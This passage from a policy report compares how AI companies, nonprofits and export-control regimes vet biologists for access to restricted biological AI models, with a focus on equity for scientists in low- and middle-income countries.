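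To get the subscriptions, however, a laboratory must have a principal investigator (the scientist who leads it) or equivalent at an academic or nonprofit research institution. Anthropic's terms specify accredited universities and nonprofit research institutes. Once Anthropic has verified the lead scientist, that person can add the rest of the laboratory, which is a simple form of vouching. A doctoral student at a verified laboratory needs only the supervisor's agreement to get a subscription, but it does not give the student access to the restricted models.

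### What OpenAI asks an organisation to promise

OpenAI has published the most detailed conditions for access. Trusted Access for Biology Research lets approved organisations use the company's mainline models more fully for biology. The GPT-Rosalind preview gives access to its most capable model for biology, under conditions set out in OpenAI's *Request access*. In both schemes, an individual applies on behalf of an organisation.

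| Requirement | Trusted Access for Biology Research | GPT-Rosalind preview |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Verifiable identity | Government ID check and basic business information |
| Organisation | Verifiable affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission | Legitimate research with clear public benefit |
| Signature | Authority to sign for the organisation, with all internal approvals | Certification that the answers are accurate, then agreement to service terms |
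| Misconduct | Policies and reporting channels | Clear reporting and compliance processes |
| Insider risk | Measures such as access reviews, separated duties and background checks where appropriate | Controls against insider risk and misuse |
| Responsible person | A named lead who monitors insider threats and use of the programme | A named person accountable for safety and oversight |
| Computer security | Prompt reporting of any breach | Enterprise-grade security, with access only for people who need it |

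A large drug company already has staff who handle insider risk, the danger that someone inside the organisation misuses the access, but a university group of four people probably does not. Such a group would also struggle with some of the controls, whatever its intentions. For example, separating duties requires one person to grant access and another to check how it is used, which is impossible for a researcher who works alone.

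The gap may be smaller in practice than on paper. Trusted Access applicants tick the statements that apply to them and warrant that those statements are true. OpenAI can ask for documents, but the published form does not require a certificate for each control. A small laboratory could write a misconduct policy in a week and name its head as the responsible lead. It is less clear how OpenAI treats an applicant who leaves a box unticked. It might ask a question, attach a condition or refuse.

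Authority to sign could be a bigger obstacle. A scientist can prove who employs them with a staff card or a web page, but committing a university to a contract usually takes a registrar, a legal office or a vice-chancellor. Those officials would have to accept an indemnity clause, under which the university pays OpenAI's damages and legal costs to third parties if someone uses the university's credentials in breach of the programme's terms. OpenAI exempts government bodies that cannot legally make this promise, which could help some state universities but not private or community laboratories.

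OpenAI can also, in its "sole discretion", suspend or end access without a refund, demand more documents or impose new conditions. It can change the terms by posting an update. The form gives no deadline for a decision and no way to appeal. An organisation that meets every condition might still not get into the GPT-Rosalind preview, since OpenAI warns that the release is small and that applicants it cannot admit now may be eligible later. A refused laboratory would not know whether OpenAI distrusted it or had run out of places.

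OpenAI's conditions look demanding compared with the NTI framework, which relaxes its checks for hosted tools. OpenAI monitors use and also asks for governance that most small laboratories lack. It may have good reasons, since someone with a stolen password could misuse a trusted account. But it treats monitoring as an additional safeguard rather than a reason to ask applicants for less proof at the start.

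Anthropic's public pages do not include a comparable list of documents for the Life Sciences Verification Program. In September the company described Mythos 5.1 as a model for vetted "individuals and organizations", which could include a scientist without an employer, but its November page refers to vetted organisations. An independent researcher could not tell from these descriptions whether to apply.

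### Supported-country lists

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of supported countries. In 2025 both lists included Nigeria and Kenya but not Iran. That September, Anthropic also barred organisations majority-owned by companies based in unsupported places, wherever those organisations operate. A Kenyan biotechnology firm with a Chinese parent company could therefore lose access even though Kenya was on the list.

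Being on Anthropic's list does not guarantee a country access to the restricted models. The technology site tbreak, which covers the United Arab Emirates, noted that the country was on the list for both the Claude app and commercial use, while access to Mythos 5.1 was narrower. The Emirates are a high-income country, but the same applied to every LMIC on the list when Anthropic confined Mythos 5.1 to US organisations.

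OpenAI's usual limits on where people may use its service presumably still apply even when a biology form has no country rule, because the biology terms are part of the customer's ordinary service agreement. The phrase "qualified applicants globally" probably means applicants in countries that OpenAI already serves.

These country lists are the bluntest part of company vetting because they exclude applicants regardless of scientific merit and treat a children's hospital the same as a weapons laboratory. Companies give little explanation of why individual countries are missing, so it is hard to know whether the reason is sanctions, local law, security or cost. Anyone who wants to change the result needs to know the reason, because a company could spend money to fix a cost problem but could not waive US sanctions.

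### Why a company might refuse a whole country

Banks faced a similar choice in the 2010s. A bank in a small country often cannot make dollar payments on its own, so it holds an account with a larger foreign bank, its correspondent, which makes the payments for it. After regulators imposed heavy fines for money laundering and breaches of sanctions, many large banks cut back on these relationships. In a World Bank survey published in 2015, about half of the banking authorities and three-quarters of the large international banks reported a decline. The number of active correspondent banks worldwide fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, according to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system.

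The large banks had a reason to close accounts in those countries even if they didn't believe most of their customers there were criminals, because the accounts earned them little. A correspondent account for a bank on a small island might bring in modest fees, but checking it properly took expert staff, and one bad customer could lead to an enormous fine, so closing the account was cheaper than working out which customers were honest.

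An AI company could reach the same conclusion about biologists. Suppose, for illustration, that learning to verify universities, identity documents and business registrations in a new country costs $30,000. That is $10 per applicant if 3,000 people apply but $10,000 if only three do, which is probably more than a small laboratory would spend on the service in a year. A refusal would apply to the whole country because most of the cost comes from learning how to check applicants there, and the company can avoid all of that cost by excluding the country.

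Liability adds to the financial risk of serving a customer. If a customer's misuse contributed to an outbreak, the damage claims and loss of reputation could far exceed what the company had earned from that customer. An indemnity clause is meant to pass some of this risk to the customer, but it protects the company only up to the amount the customer can pay. A community laboratory with few assets cannot cover a large claim. The clause therefore gives the company a reason to prefer rich institutions, even when it thinks a poorer one is equally honest.

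AI companies differ from banks in several ways that weaken the comparison. Banks had specific legal duties and had seen competitors fined, whereas no binding rules yet specify whom AI companies must vet for biological use. A correspondent bank deals with another bank and may know little about that bank's customers, while an AI host sees users' requests. The host can answer some requests and refuse others, but a bank deciding whether to keep an account cannot as easily offer partial service. A company that has promised to help science also has some reason to serve researchers at a loss, as with Anthropic's free seats.

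The decline of a fifth in correspondent banking relationships does not mean that a fifth of customers lost service, because some of the decline came from banks that merged or found another correspondent. The banking record does show that private gatekeepers can abandon poor markets when checking customers costs more than their business is worth. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said that liability explains its country list. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether biological AI providers have abandoned poor markets for this reason without figures on applications and refusals.

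### Who gets to define a legitimate scientist

The Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani online rights organisation, objected to company control soon after OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind. In *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026), it asks who defines a "legitimate" user and how companies will treat researchers outside Western institutions fairly. The item is short, relies on unnamed experts and gives no example of a scientist being refused access. Still, OpenAI's terms give the objection considerable support, because the company writes the definition, applies it and can change it, and a refused applicant has no stated right to an explanation.

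Commercial interests add to the concern. The Korea Times' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026) reports that Anthropic has built a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area and bought the company Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock. A spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery, and the company says it wants to work on needs that industry neglects. The report contains no allegation that Anthropic has misused an application, but a small laboratory with one promising idea might still hesitate to describe an unpublished project to a company with growing ambitions in biology.

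Anthropic is introducing a monitoring system in which customers keep their data in cloud storage they control. Automated checks run there, and by default the customer does any human review. This addresses much of the privacy concern for enterprises, but a laboratory without its own cloud account or anyone to run it may have to accept Anthropic's 30-day storage instead.

Companies argue that someone has to keep dangerous users out, and that they are the ones who can spot them. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had cut off researchers who hid their location and the purpose of work resembling bioweapons research, according to a New York Times account relayed in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. A committee that had read only these researchers' publications might have approved them.

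*Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reports the company's claim that multiple accounts had used its models in ways that "could support" weapons development. Anthropic did not know whether the researchers meant any harm. The Korea Times notes that the announcement met some scepticism. Outsiders have only the company's description to go on, and the company benefits if people believe its monitoring works.

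Another problem with treating a hidden location as a warning sign is that anyone in an unsupported country has to conceal where they are to use the model at all, whether they want to build a weapon or treat malaria. The country list therefore causes some of the behaviour that later looks suspicious. Concealing the purpose of the work is stronger evidence, although a scientist whose harmless questions keep triggering a filter might also start to word them vaguely. Anthropic was probably right to act on the combination, but concealment might be less common if honest researchers in those countries had a way to apply.

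The Digital Rights Foundation's item also reports experts' calls for stronger government oversight. That could mean a law that requires companies to give reasons, hear appeals and publish refusals by country, but leaves the decisions to them. Officials could also choose the users themselves, which could bring back nationality and location rules. Researchers in LMICs would benefit considerably from the first approach but might lose access under the second.

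Having more than one company do the vetting gives scientists a modest protection against unfair decisions. A scientist whom OpenAI turns down can apply to Anthropic, whereas a refusal by the only government authority may be final. The protection weakens if companies share exclusion lists, as Feldman and colleagues propose, or if they all adopt the same conditions. It also doesn't help scientists in countries that every company excludes, who may look for a model that requires no vetting.

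### How the three applicants would fare

Applicant A, the virologist at a Nigerian state university, has a reasonable chance with both companies, provided that Nigeria remains on their lists. Using a personal email address would slow the application, but OpenAI asks for a verifiable affiliation and does not say it requires an institutional address. Neither of its current forms mentions a biosafety committee, although its older scheme considered biosafety controls. A's main problem is likely to be the university's administration, because someone with authority must sign and someone must take responsibility for insider risk. If Nigerian law stops a state university from promising to cover OpenAI's losses, A could use the exemption for government bodies. Otherwise the application might sit in a legal office for months.

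A could get free seats from Anthropic quickly by qualifying as the head of a laboratory at an accredited university. The seats would cover ordinary use, with research questions going to Opus. For Mythos, A would have to apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program, which may not have begun international enrolment. If A's project were an early-warning system for Lassa fever, which recurs in Nigeria, OpenAI's biodefence programme would be a better choice because it invites applicants from abroad and pays for the model.

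Applicant B, the independent bioinformatician in Kenya, does badly under OpenAI's rules because B has no organisation to sign for. If the community laboratory were a registered body with a biology mission, it could apply and its director could name B as a user. It would still have to describe controls designed for much larger organisations and accept an indemnity that could bankrupt it. As an individual, B would not qualify for Anthropic's free seats but could apply for the project credits, which are open to any researcher. B's best hope is that Anthropic meant its September reference to vetted individuals. In the meantime, B can use the public Fable model and get answers to research questions from Opus, which is more than B would get from an operator that simply refused.

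Applicant C's credentials would make no difference, because neither company would offer the service in Iran. A job at a university in Nairobi would remove that barrier, because the companies' lists are based on where people and organisations are. The government ID check for GPT-Rosalind would still show that C has an Iranian passport, and OpenAI does not say what it would do then. From Tehran, C could use either company's models only by pretending to be somewhere else, which could make an honest scientist look like the people whose accounts Anthropic closed.

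## The case for nonprofit or international vetting and whom it excludes

A nonprofit or international body does not have to earn money from the researchers it approves or answer to any one government. Supporters hope it would therefore read applications that a company or a state would reject unread. Nonprofit vetting for biological AI is still rare and small. The most useful evidence comes from a large platform still at the planning stage and from two older services, GISAID and Research4Life, which decide which scientists may use virus sequences and academic journals, respectively.

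### Why a nonprofit might reach more researchers

An AI company has little reason to learn how to vet biologists in a country where it expects only a few customers. A foundation that exists to prevent epidemics could decide that a single Lassa fever laboratory justifies the cost. It could also share what it learned about local universities and documents with every developer that used its service.

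A shared vetting platform could let one approval cover many tools. Carter and Butchello expect shared platforms to make vetting clearer, more consistent and more efficient, especially for tools at risk levels 3 and 4, where the checks need continuing money and staff. They want funders to pay for them and to offer free or low-cost computing to developers who follow the access rules. A participant in their project stressed that every legitimate user should have free or low-cost access, which a donor can arrange more easily than a business can.

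A politically independent operator could attract scientists who would avoid a government platform. Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* points out that governments can restrict funding, manipulate data or block access to their databases during a political dispute, and that scientists overseas may not trust them. A researcher who would not give her name to an American national laboratory or her own health ministry might give it to an international body.

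A nonprofit can also put LMIC scientists on the committee that writes the criteria and hears appeals. A member from a Nigerian university would know whether a missing biosafety committee is a sign of carelessness or normal for an institution of that size. Companies and governments can ask these scientists for advice, but a nonprofit can more easily give them votes because it has no shareholders or national electorate to satisfy first.

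Freedom from sales pressure could also make a nonprofit's staff more cautious than a company's. A company loses a customer when it refuses an honest scientist, but a nonprofit's managers may not notice any loss. The nonprofit could, however, lose its donors if it approved someone who went on to cause an outbreak. It might avoid becoming too cautious if it counted wrongful refusals as failures and published them.

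### CEPI's planned platform

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) is planning an AI platform called the Pandemic Preparedness Engine, meant to help scientists develop a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat. *How AI is reshaping global preparedness for infectious disease* (Thomsen and Hatchett, 2026) describes a system that would combine data on outbreaks, viral evolution, clinical trials and manufacturing, and propose vaccine designs. CEPI leads the project with the University of Chicago and the European Vaccine Hub. The World Economic Forum hosts it and announced its launch in Davos in January 2026.

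Despite the launch, the engine is not yet operating. Carter and Olsen write in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, which followed a workshop in March 2026, that technical development is "just beginning". In June, CEPI's *Artificial intelligence* page still described the engine in the future tense. CEPI intends to vet users but therefore has no record yet of approving or refusing them.

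CEPI is unusually explicit about its aims on equity. Wahome warns in *Building a global AI platform for pandemic preparedness* that AI could widen the gap between nations by concentrating technology and expertise in a few of them. CEPI proposes a network of regional computing hubs, which it calls AI factories, so that laboratories would not need powerful computers of their own. CEPI's *Responsibly unleashing artificial intelligence in pandemic preparedness* promises scientists access whether they work in Korea, Rwanda or the United States.

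The same organisation promises "rigorous vetting of researchers". Sarah Carter, a biosecurity consultant at CEPI, co-wrote the NTI framework. The plan she describes with Mats Olsen has similar tiers of verification, and CEPI intends to define clear, objective criteria for every tier in advance. Software that CEPI calls a biosecurity agent could also monitor the system and flag possible misuse.

CEPI will use the same tiers to protect human genomes, clinical records, commercial designs, and data covered by international sharing agreements. A researcher might therefore be refused a dataset because of a drug company's licence, even if nobody doubted the researcher's purpose. Carter and Olsen also expect anyone who needs the full range of data and tools to have a close relationship with CEPI and its partners, backed by legal agreements. A vaccine manufacturer that CEPI already funds will easily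 meet that requirement, but a university laboratory that has never worked with CEPI may have to search for an authorised signatory, as it would with OpenAI.

CEPI and the African regional office of the World Health Organization (WHO) discussed access at a workshop in Nairobi on 3 and 4 March 2026. According to Carter and Olsen, participants there and at an earlier meeting of international experts wanted decisions about which users to trust and which institutions are legitimate to depend on context and be consistent with equitable access. They also wanted the governance of those decisions to be "representative, transparent, and trusted".

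Criteria fixed in advance can conflict with decisions that depend on context. A fixed list protects applicants from an official's whim, but one that requires a biosafety committee will exclude Applicant A. Discretion could let A in but could also hide favouritism. CEPI could reduce the conflict by fixing what applicants must show, such as institutional oversight, while accepting different evidence of it in different places. Someone would still have to judge unusual cases, which is why the demand for representative governance matters.

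CEPI has not yet met that demand. The three organisations that lead the project are based in Europe and the United States, and Carter and Olsen say only that approaches to governance are under development. CEPI plans to set up the regional hubs with governments and to respect national sovereignty, so a government that hosts a hub might want a say over who uses it. It could then turn away the same critics that it might reject under a national vetting scheme.

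### What GISAID asks of its users

GISAID holds the genomes of influenza viruses, the coronavirus that causes COVID-19 and some other pathogens. To get a login, scientists must prove their identity to GISAID and accept an access agreement. Users promise to credit the laboratories that collected and sequenced each sample, and to collaborate with the originating laboratory where appropriate. They may not share the data with unregistered people or attach restrictions to it, for example by including a sequence in a patent application.

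GISAID licenses only individuals, not institutions. Its *Get Help with an Issue* explains that a group email address can lead to a refusal and asks applicants for an individual address issued by their institution. Carter and Butchello treat an institutional address as a requirement, but GISAID's registration page warns only that a Gmail or Yahoo address is likely to lower an applicant's priority or cause significant delays. For a virologist working during an outbreak, a long delay might be almost as harmful as a refusal.

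GISAID promises equal treatment "irrespective of any scientific credentials", so an applicant needs no publications, grant or project plan. Its vetting is roughly as demanding as the affiliation check in the NTI framework. At WHO's talks on sharing pathogen data, GISAID presented registration as a protection against falsified sequences, which is a different task from stopping someone who wants to design a weapon. An operator controlling access to a level 4 tool would have to ask for more, and would probably exclude more people.

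### Why laboratories in poorer countries chose GISAID

*Ethics and governance challenges related to genomic data sharing in southern Africa* (Moodley, Cengiz et al., 2022) traces the demand for a controlled database to a history of exploitation. In 2007 Indonesia refused to share samples of H5N1 bird flu with WHO after its officials learned that an Australian company planned to make a vaccine from such samples. No arrangement guaranteed LMICs access to the vaccine. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–14, about 50,000 samples left Africa without consent or export permits.

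Anyone can download sequences anonymously from the main open databases, so a well-equipped laboratory abroad can publish an analysis before the people who collected the samples. GISAID's registered users have at least promised to credit those people in exchange for access. Scientists and government bodies negotiated these terms over 18 months up to May 2008, with commercial developers also taking part, according to GISAID's *Database Access Agreement*.

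In early 2021, hundreds of scientists called for fully open sharing of coronavirus genomes (Van Noorden, 2021, *Scientists call for fully open sharing of coronavirus genome data*). Other researchers replied that GISAID's restrictions encouraged fast sharing because they protected the people who provided the data. Almost all African countries have shared coronavirus sequences through GISAID, according to Moodley and colleagues. GISAID says the average country deposits about 90% of its coronavirus sequences there and nowhere else. That is evidence of trust, but it also means that losing a GISAID account is serious for anyone who studies the virus.

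Many African scientists wanted a gatekeeper because it protected work they had done. With biological AI, they are more often asking to use something other people built, so a gatekeeper does less for them. GISAID's popularity shows that LMIC scientists will accept identity checks from a nonprofit when they get something in return, but it is weaker evidence that they would trust a nonprofit to judge whether they deserve access to a tool.

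GISAID's nonprofit status did not make its governance representative either. Moodley and colleagues found that its governing bodies had no members from Africa, and that Indonesia and China were the only LMICs represented. They asked GISAID to add African researchers. One of these critics, Tulio de Oliveira, led the team credited with identifying the omicron variant, whose sequence southern African scientists had shared through GISAID. The criticism thus came from people who valued the database and wanted to keep its protections.

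### The dispute over suspended access

Complaints about how GISAID controls access go back several years. In March 2021, Science's *Critics decry access, transparency issues with key trove of coronavirus sequences* reported on a dozen scientists who were unhappy with how GISAID had treated them. One of them, Hinrichs, had lost access to two convenient data files and had to download sequences 10,000 at a time. Her repeated requests to restore access failed, and her family trees of the virus went out of date.

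On 21 March 2023, GISAID (2023) told a group of scientists by email, including Florence Débarre and Edward Holmes, that it had temporarily suspended their credentials "pending investigation". The email cited complaints about their use of certain data. Because GISAID suspended them before finishing its investigation, any scientist it later cleared would still have lost working time. *Science* reported the following month that GISAID might have cut off some researchers in retaliation for disagreeing with it. GISAID denied this and said it was working to improve its governance and operations, according to the *South China Morning Post*.

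In Science Chronicle (2025), a GISAID spokesperson defended the suspension of scientists who had posted a report on Zenodo, an open research repository. The spokesperson said the scientists published the report knowing that this would break the access agreement, which left GISAID no other choice. The spokesperson added that GISAID usually does not need to suspend users who help to resolve a complaint.

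The latest dispute concerns data feeds, which deliver large quantities of sequences automatically to public dashboards and other tools. GISAID's *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026) gives its reasons for ending four of them:

- An evolutionary biologist let unregistered people use the data and shared the login for the feed.
- The developers of a dashboard kept drawing data while leaving the dashboard out of date for long periods.
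- Another dashboard let people download details of more than 17 million viruses, and its developer opened an anonymous route to the data after promising not to.
- The developer of software for displaying viral family trees had used the feed to produce regional data packages, most of which nobody was downloading any more.

GISAID says all four kept their ordinary accounts and could do research like any other user. It says its Compliance Board heard an appeal from the developers of the outdated dashboard and upheld the decision. It also says it offered to keep supporting the family trees, and that the developer welcomed the offer but never followed up.

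That developer is Nextstrain, a project that tracks how viruses evolve. Bedford and Neher (2026), in *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds*, reject the official reason. They say the regional packages were only a by-product, created because GISAID's rules stopped them from sharing the data in other ways, and they cite emails from 2020 as evidence. Their feed has not been updated since 1 October 2025, and in February 2026 they said it was probably gone for good. They have continued their analyses with open data and issued a joint reply with members of three other affected projects.

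Sharing a login is the more serious accusation. If the biologist did so, GISAID had good reason to act, because contributors had supplied their sequences on the understanding that every user would accept the same terms. The unpopular data packages harmed nobody, so ending the feed over them was harsh. Outsiders cannot easily tell what happened. GISAID has released some of its letters in redacted form, which is more than many operators would do, but its staff chose what to release and its own board heard the appeal.

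Most of the best-known complainants about GISAID work at prominent institutions in rich countries. They could publicise their cases, and several could switch to open data. A little-known scientist in an LMIC would find it harder to interest a journalist. GISAID does not appear to publish refusals and suspensions by country, so outsiders cannot tell whether such scientists lose access more often.

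### Research4Life's country list

Research4Life began in 2001 as a three-year pilot led by WHO. It gives institutions in poorer countries free or low-cost access to academic journals, books and databases. *Research4Life turns 25*, published by the academic publishers' trade association STM, counts more than 12,000 institutions in 120 countries and territories, and more than 250,000 publications and databases from over 200 publishers. The UN agency for intellectual property puts the number of countries at 125 (WIPO, 2026).

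Research4Life is a useful comparison because it uses a country list and institutional registration to decide eligibility for thousands of institutions at very low cost. However, it allocates a subsidy and does not screen anyone for dangerous intentions. Institutions in Group A countries pay nothing, while those in Group B pay $1,500 a year.

Research4Life's *Eligibility criteria* assign countries to the two groups. Countries on the UN's list of least developed countries get free access. For other countries, the criteria combine the size of the economy with income per person and measures of health and development. Any country with a gross national income above $1 trillion is ineligible, even if its income per person is low.

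The ceiling excludes India, Brazil and Indonesia. South Africa, the Philippines and Iran are also missing from the list in WIPO's *Eligibility*, which covers the agency's own part of the programme. A poor rural college in India gets nothing, while colleges in Dominica qualify for free access even though average income there is several times India's. The criteria page doesn't explain the ceiling, which may exist because publishers want to keep selling subscriptions in large markets.

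On the other hand, the list includes Cuba, North Korea and Syria, whose nationals the US pathogen program has barred. An international partnership can evidently offer at least journals to scientists in countries that a powerful government treats as enemies. Scientists in a listed country may not get every journal, though, because what publishers offer varies by country and type of institution.

A scientist in an eligible country also needs an eligible employer. Research4Life accepts universities, research institutes, teaching hospitals, government offices, national libraries, agricultural extension centres and local non-governmental organisations. It tells people at registered universities to get access from their librarian. This employer requirement excludes commercial start-ups, independent researchers and anyone whose university has never registered. Refugee camps that meet UN criteria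 qualify for free access in any country, so the programme can relax its country rule for particular groups.

Registration does not guarantee use. Research4Life's own user review found the resource relevant to people who knew about it and had suitable training and infrastructure (Research4Life, 2024). A nonprofit AI operator could likewise approve every honest applicant in Malawi and still reach only researchers who had heard of the scheme and had a reliable internet connection.

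### Host-country law, donors and suppliers

A body with an international mandate is still subject to the law wherever it has an office, a bank account or computers. GISAID belongs to a German association, Freunde von GISAID, so German law and European Union sanctions bind it. CEPI has its headquarters in Norway, and one of its partners in the engine is an American university. If sanctions law forbids one of these organisations from serving an Iranian university, the organisation can ask for a licence or look for an exemption, but it cannot waive the ban. This is an inference from the organisations' legal position, not a finding from cases in which they refused scientists.

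Some of the legal risk passes to users. Moodley and colleagues note that people who register with GISAID agree to comply with all applicable laws when using the data, including laws on exporting and importing technology. A scientist in a sanctioned country could therefore receive a login and still not know whether using it was legal.

A UN agency has more protection because treaties usually shield it from its host country's courts, but that protection does not extend to its suppliers. If WHO had run a vetting service for biologists using Claude Fable 5, its approved users would have lost the model in June 2026 along with everyone else. Research4Life avoids some of this problem because US sanctions law exempts most published information. A hosted AI model is a computing service, so a nonprofit could not assume the exemption would cover it.

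Donors are another source of pressure. allAfrica's *CEPI Launches Global Plan to Secure the Future* reports that CEPI is asking governments, philanthropies and other partners for $2.5 billion for its next five-year strategy. The US State Department has committed $50 million to CEPI for work on Bundibugyo virus, which causes a form of Ebola. Nothing suggests that the department asked for a say in who may use the engine. But a government that gives that much could object to CEPI admitting scientists from a hostile country, and CEPI would have to decide whether their access was worth the risk to its vaccine programmes. CEPI could resist such objections more easily if no single donor paid for a large share of its budget.

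Research4Life depends on the companies whose products it distributes. STM puts the programme's operating budget at $200,000 and describes it as too small. Spread over 12,000 institutions, that is about $17 each, which could not pay for a careful check of even one researcher at each. Publishers also help govern the programme. Sherer (2026) wrote *Research4Life turns 25* as Springer Nature's representative on its Executive Council. This arrangement has kept publishers supplying journals for 25 years, but it gives them a say in rules that affect their own sales. A nonprofit that offered companies' AI models at a discount might have to make a similar compromise.

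### The three applicants under nonprofit rules

The table applies GISAID's and Research4Life's rules as they stand. The entries for CEPI's engine are guesses from its published plans.

| Scheme | Applicant A, virologist in Nigeria | Applicant B, independent bioinformatician in Kenya | Applicant C, university scientist in Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| GISAID | Probably passes, after a delay | May pass as an individual | May pass, subject to sanctions and export law |
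| Research4Life | Passes if the university registers and pays | Passes only through an eligible organisation | Excluded by the country list |
| CEPI's planned engine | Good chance if the criteria allow for context | Uncertain without an institution | Doubtful for high-risk tools |

Applicant A would probably do better with a nonprofit than with the other operators. Neither GISAID nor Research4Life mentions a biosafety committee, and A's personal email address would slow a GISAID registration but not necessarily stop it. Nigeria is in Research4Life's Group B, so the university would have to pay $1,500 a year for the journals. CEPI's engine will cover Lassa fever, which gives CEPI a reason to want Nigerian virologists among its users. For the riskiest tools, A might still need the university's lawyers to approve an agreement.

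Applicant B could apply alone to only one of the two working systems. GISAID licenses individuals, so B could apply with a national identity card and no publications, though the lack of an institutional email address might cause a long wait. Research4Life offers free access in Kenya but registers only organisations. B's community laboratory might qualify as a local non-governmental organisation, which would let B use the journals. CEPI's plans refer to both "trusted users" and "legitimate institutions", and B's chances depend on whether a trusted user must belong to a legitimate institution.

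Applicant C could at least apply for a GISAID login, since the registration page lists no excluded countries. Research4Life would reject C because Iran falls outside its economic criteria, without making any judgement about Iranian science. CEPI wants responsible users "in any part of the world" to have the tools they need, and a representative committee might well conclude that C was a responsible user. The committee would then have to find a host, a model supplier and a funder that could all lawfully serve a university in Tehran.

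## What equity objections from the Global South ask for

A fair-minded committee could approve Applicant C and still find no supplier whose government would let it serve a university in Tehran. Developing countries complained about this kind of dependence on foreign governments decades before biological AI existed. Diplomats and campaigners often call these countries the Global South when they act or speak as a group. People who object to vetting on these countries' behalf usually combine three complaints, each with a different remedy, into one demand for equity.

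One complaint is that too few scientists in LMICs get access. An operator could meet it by approving more of them, and refusal figures by country would show whether it had. Another is that the people who must satisfy the rules had no part in writing them. The remedy is to give them votes, publish reasons for decisions and allow appeals. A third is that the countries that supply biological technology have long decided who else may have it, and that vetting for AI extends this power to a new product. Approving more applicants does not meet this complaint if suppliers can still withdraw access when they choose.

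An operator can satisfy one complaint and ignore the others. For example, a company could approve every honest virologist in Kenya without giving any Kenyan a say in its criteria, while a committee with an African majority could write criteria so strict that few Africans passed. The Digital Rights Foundation's objection to GPT-Rosalind combines the complaints about procedure and distribution.

### Two promises in one treaty

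The historical complaint rests on the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1975 that bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Article III bars member states from transferring such weapons to anyone or helping any state, group or organisation make or acquire them. Under Article X, members must facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful purposes, and have a right to take part in it. They must also carry out the treaty without hampering one another's economic or technological development.

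These promises can conflict because the same fermenter can grow a vaccine strain or a weapon. A government that refuses to export one can cite Article III, while a buyer that wants to make vaccines can cite Article X. The treaty doesn't specify how much suspicion justifies a refusal, and it created no court or agency to settle such disputes. A hosted AI model would raise the same dispute, and it is also unclear whether access to one counts as an exchange of scientific information.

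### The dispute over the Australia Group

In the 1980s, a United Nations investigation of chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq war found that ingredients and equipment for the weapons had come from several Western states. A group of mostly Western governments responded in 1985 by forming the Australia Group, which coordinates its members' export controls. It added biological weapons to its remit in 1991. According to *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025), the 42 member states and the European Union agree on five lists of items that exporters need a licence to sell abroad, including pathogens, laboratory and production equipment, and related software and technology.

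Each member government makes its own licensing decisions, but members notify one another of refusals. Under a "no undercut" policy, a member must also consult any member that has refused a sale before approving essentially the same one. A laboratory that one supplier turns down may therefore find other suppliers wary too. The exclusion lists that some researchers want AI providers to share could have a similar effect.

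A new member needs the consent of all existing members and must make, export or tranship items on the lists. A country that only buys these items therefore cannot get a vote, however much the lists affect its laboratories. Since 2007 only Mexico and India have joined, and no African state belongs. Other countries can declare that they follow the group's rules, which gives them information and assistance but no vote. Kazakhstan did so in 2015, and Albania and Montenegro followed in 2025.

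The main critics belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries. Brockmann traces their objection to the negotiations on a chemical weapons treaty, where non-aligned states argued that barriers to trade in chemicals should not be allowed. After 1991 the group also became a major point of contention in talks on verifying the biological weapons treaty.

Azerbaijan spoke for the Non-Aligned Movement at the Biological Weapons Convention's annual meeting in December 2019. The Non-Aligned Movement (2019) said that members should treat "unjustified restrictions" on technology needed to detect, diagnose and control infectious disease as a violation of Article X. It also warned against "undue restrictions" among member states and objected to any hindrance to peaceful work such as vaccine development. The statement does not name the Australia Group, but it describes the kind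 of controls the group coordinates.

The movement accepted that export controls have a place, but wanted all the treaty's members to negotiate non-discriminatory guidelines for them. The demand is mainly procedural, with a historical grievance behind it. The statement gives no example of a laboratory that lost equipment or abandoned a project because of a refused licence, so it is poor evidence of how many scientists the controls have held back.

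The Australia Group replies that controls make trade possible. It said after its June meeting in Paris that effective national controls provide the "confidence, trust and assurance" that sales of sensitive goods require (Australia Group, 2026). It made the same claim about peaceful scientific cooperation in a joint statement for its 40th anniversary. Its guidelines also commit members not to impede trade or cooperation that could not contribute to weapons programmes. The group also said in June that each member keeps sovereign control over licensing, so the group as a body does not refuse anyone.

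This argument has some merit, because an exporter will sell more readily to a country that can stop the goods from being passed on. Brockmann points to a growing body of research on economic benefits for countries that adopted comprehensive controls. But greater trade addresses only the complaint about distribution, not the question of why a country should accept lists it had no vote on. Outsiders also cannot easily check the claim about trade, because the group keeps its members' refusal notices confidential.

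Kazakhstan's record suggests that a government can accept the rules and still resent how suppliers use them. Kazakhstan follows the Australia Group's lists, yet it voted for all three UN resolutions on "peaceful uses" of technology that China proposed in 2021, 2022 and 2024. Many states understood the resolutions as criticism of the export-control groups, and every Australia Group member voted against them or abstained. The votes are only loose evidence about biology, because Brockmann thinks the resolutions also drew support from governments with grievances about sanctions and reflected the rivalry between China and the United States.

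At the treaty's 2022 review conference, members decided to develop a mechanism to support cooperation under Article X. This decision was key to reaching consensus, according to CBW Events, which reports on the treaty's meetings. Four years later, members were still negotiating the mechanism, and the Australia Group encouraged progress in its June statement. The group also discussed the benefits and risks of AI in Paris, but its statement announces no controls on AI models. If the group did add such controls, the movement's complaint would apply directly to biological AI.

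### Why developing countries want database users registered

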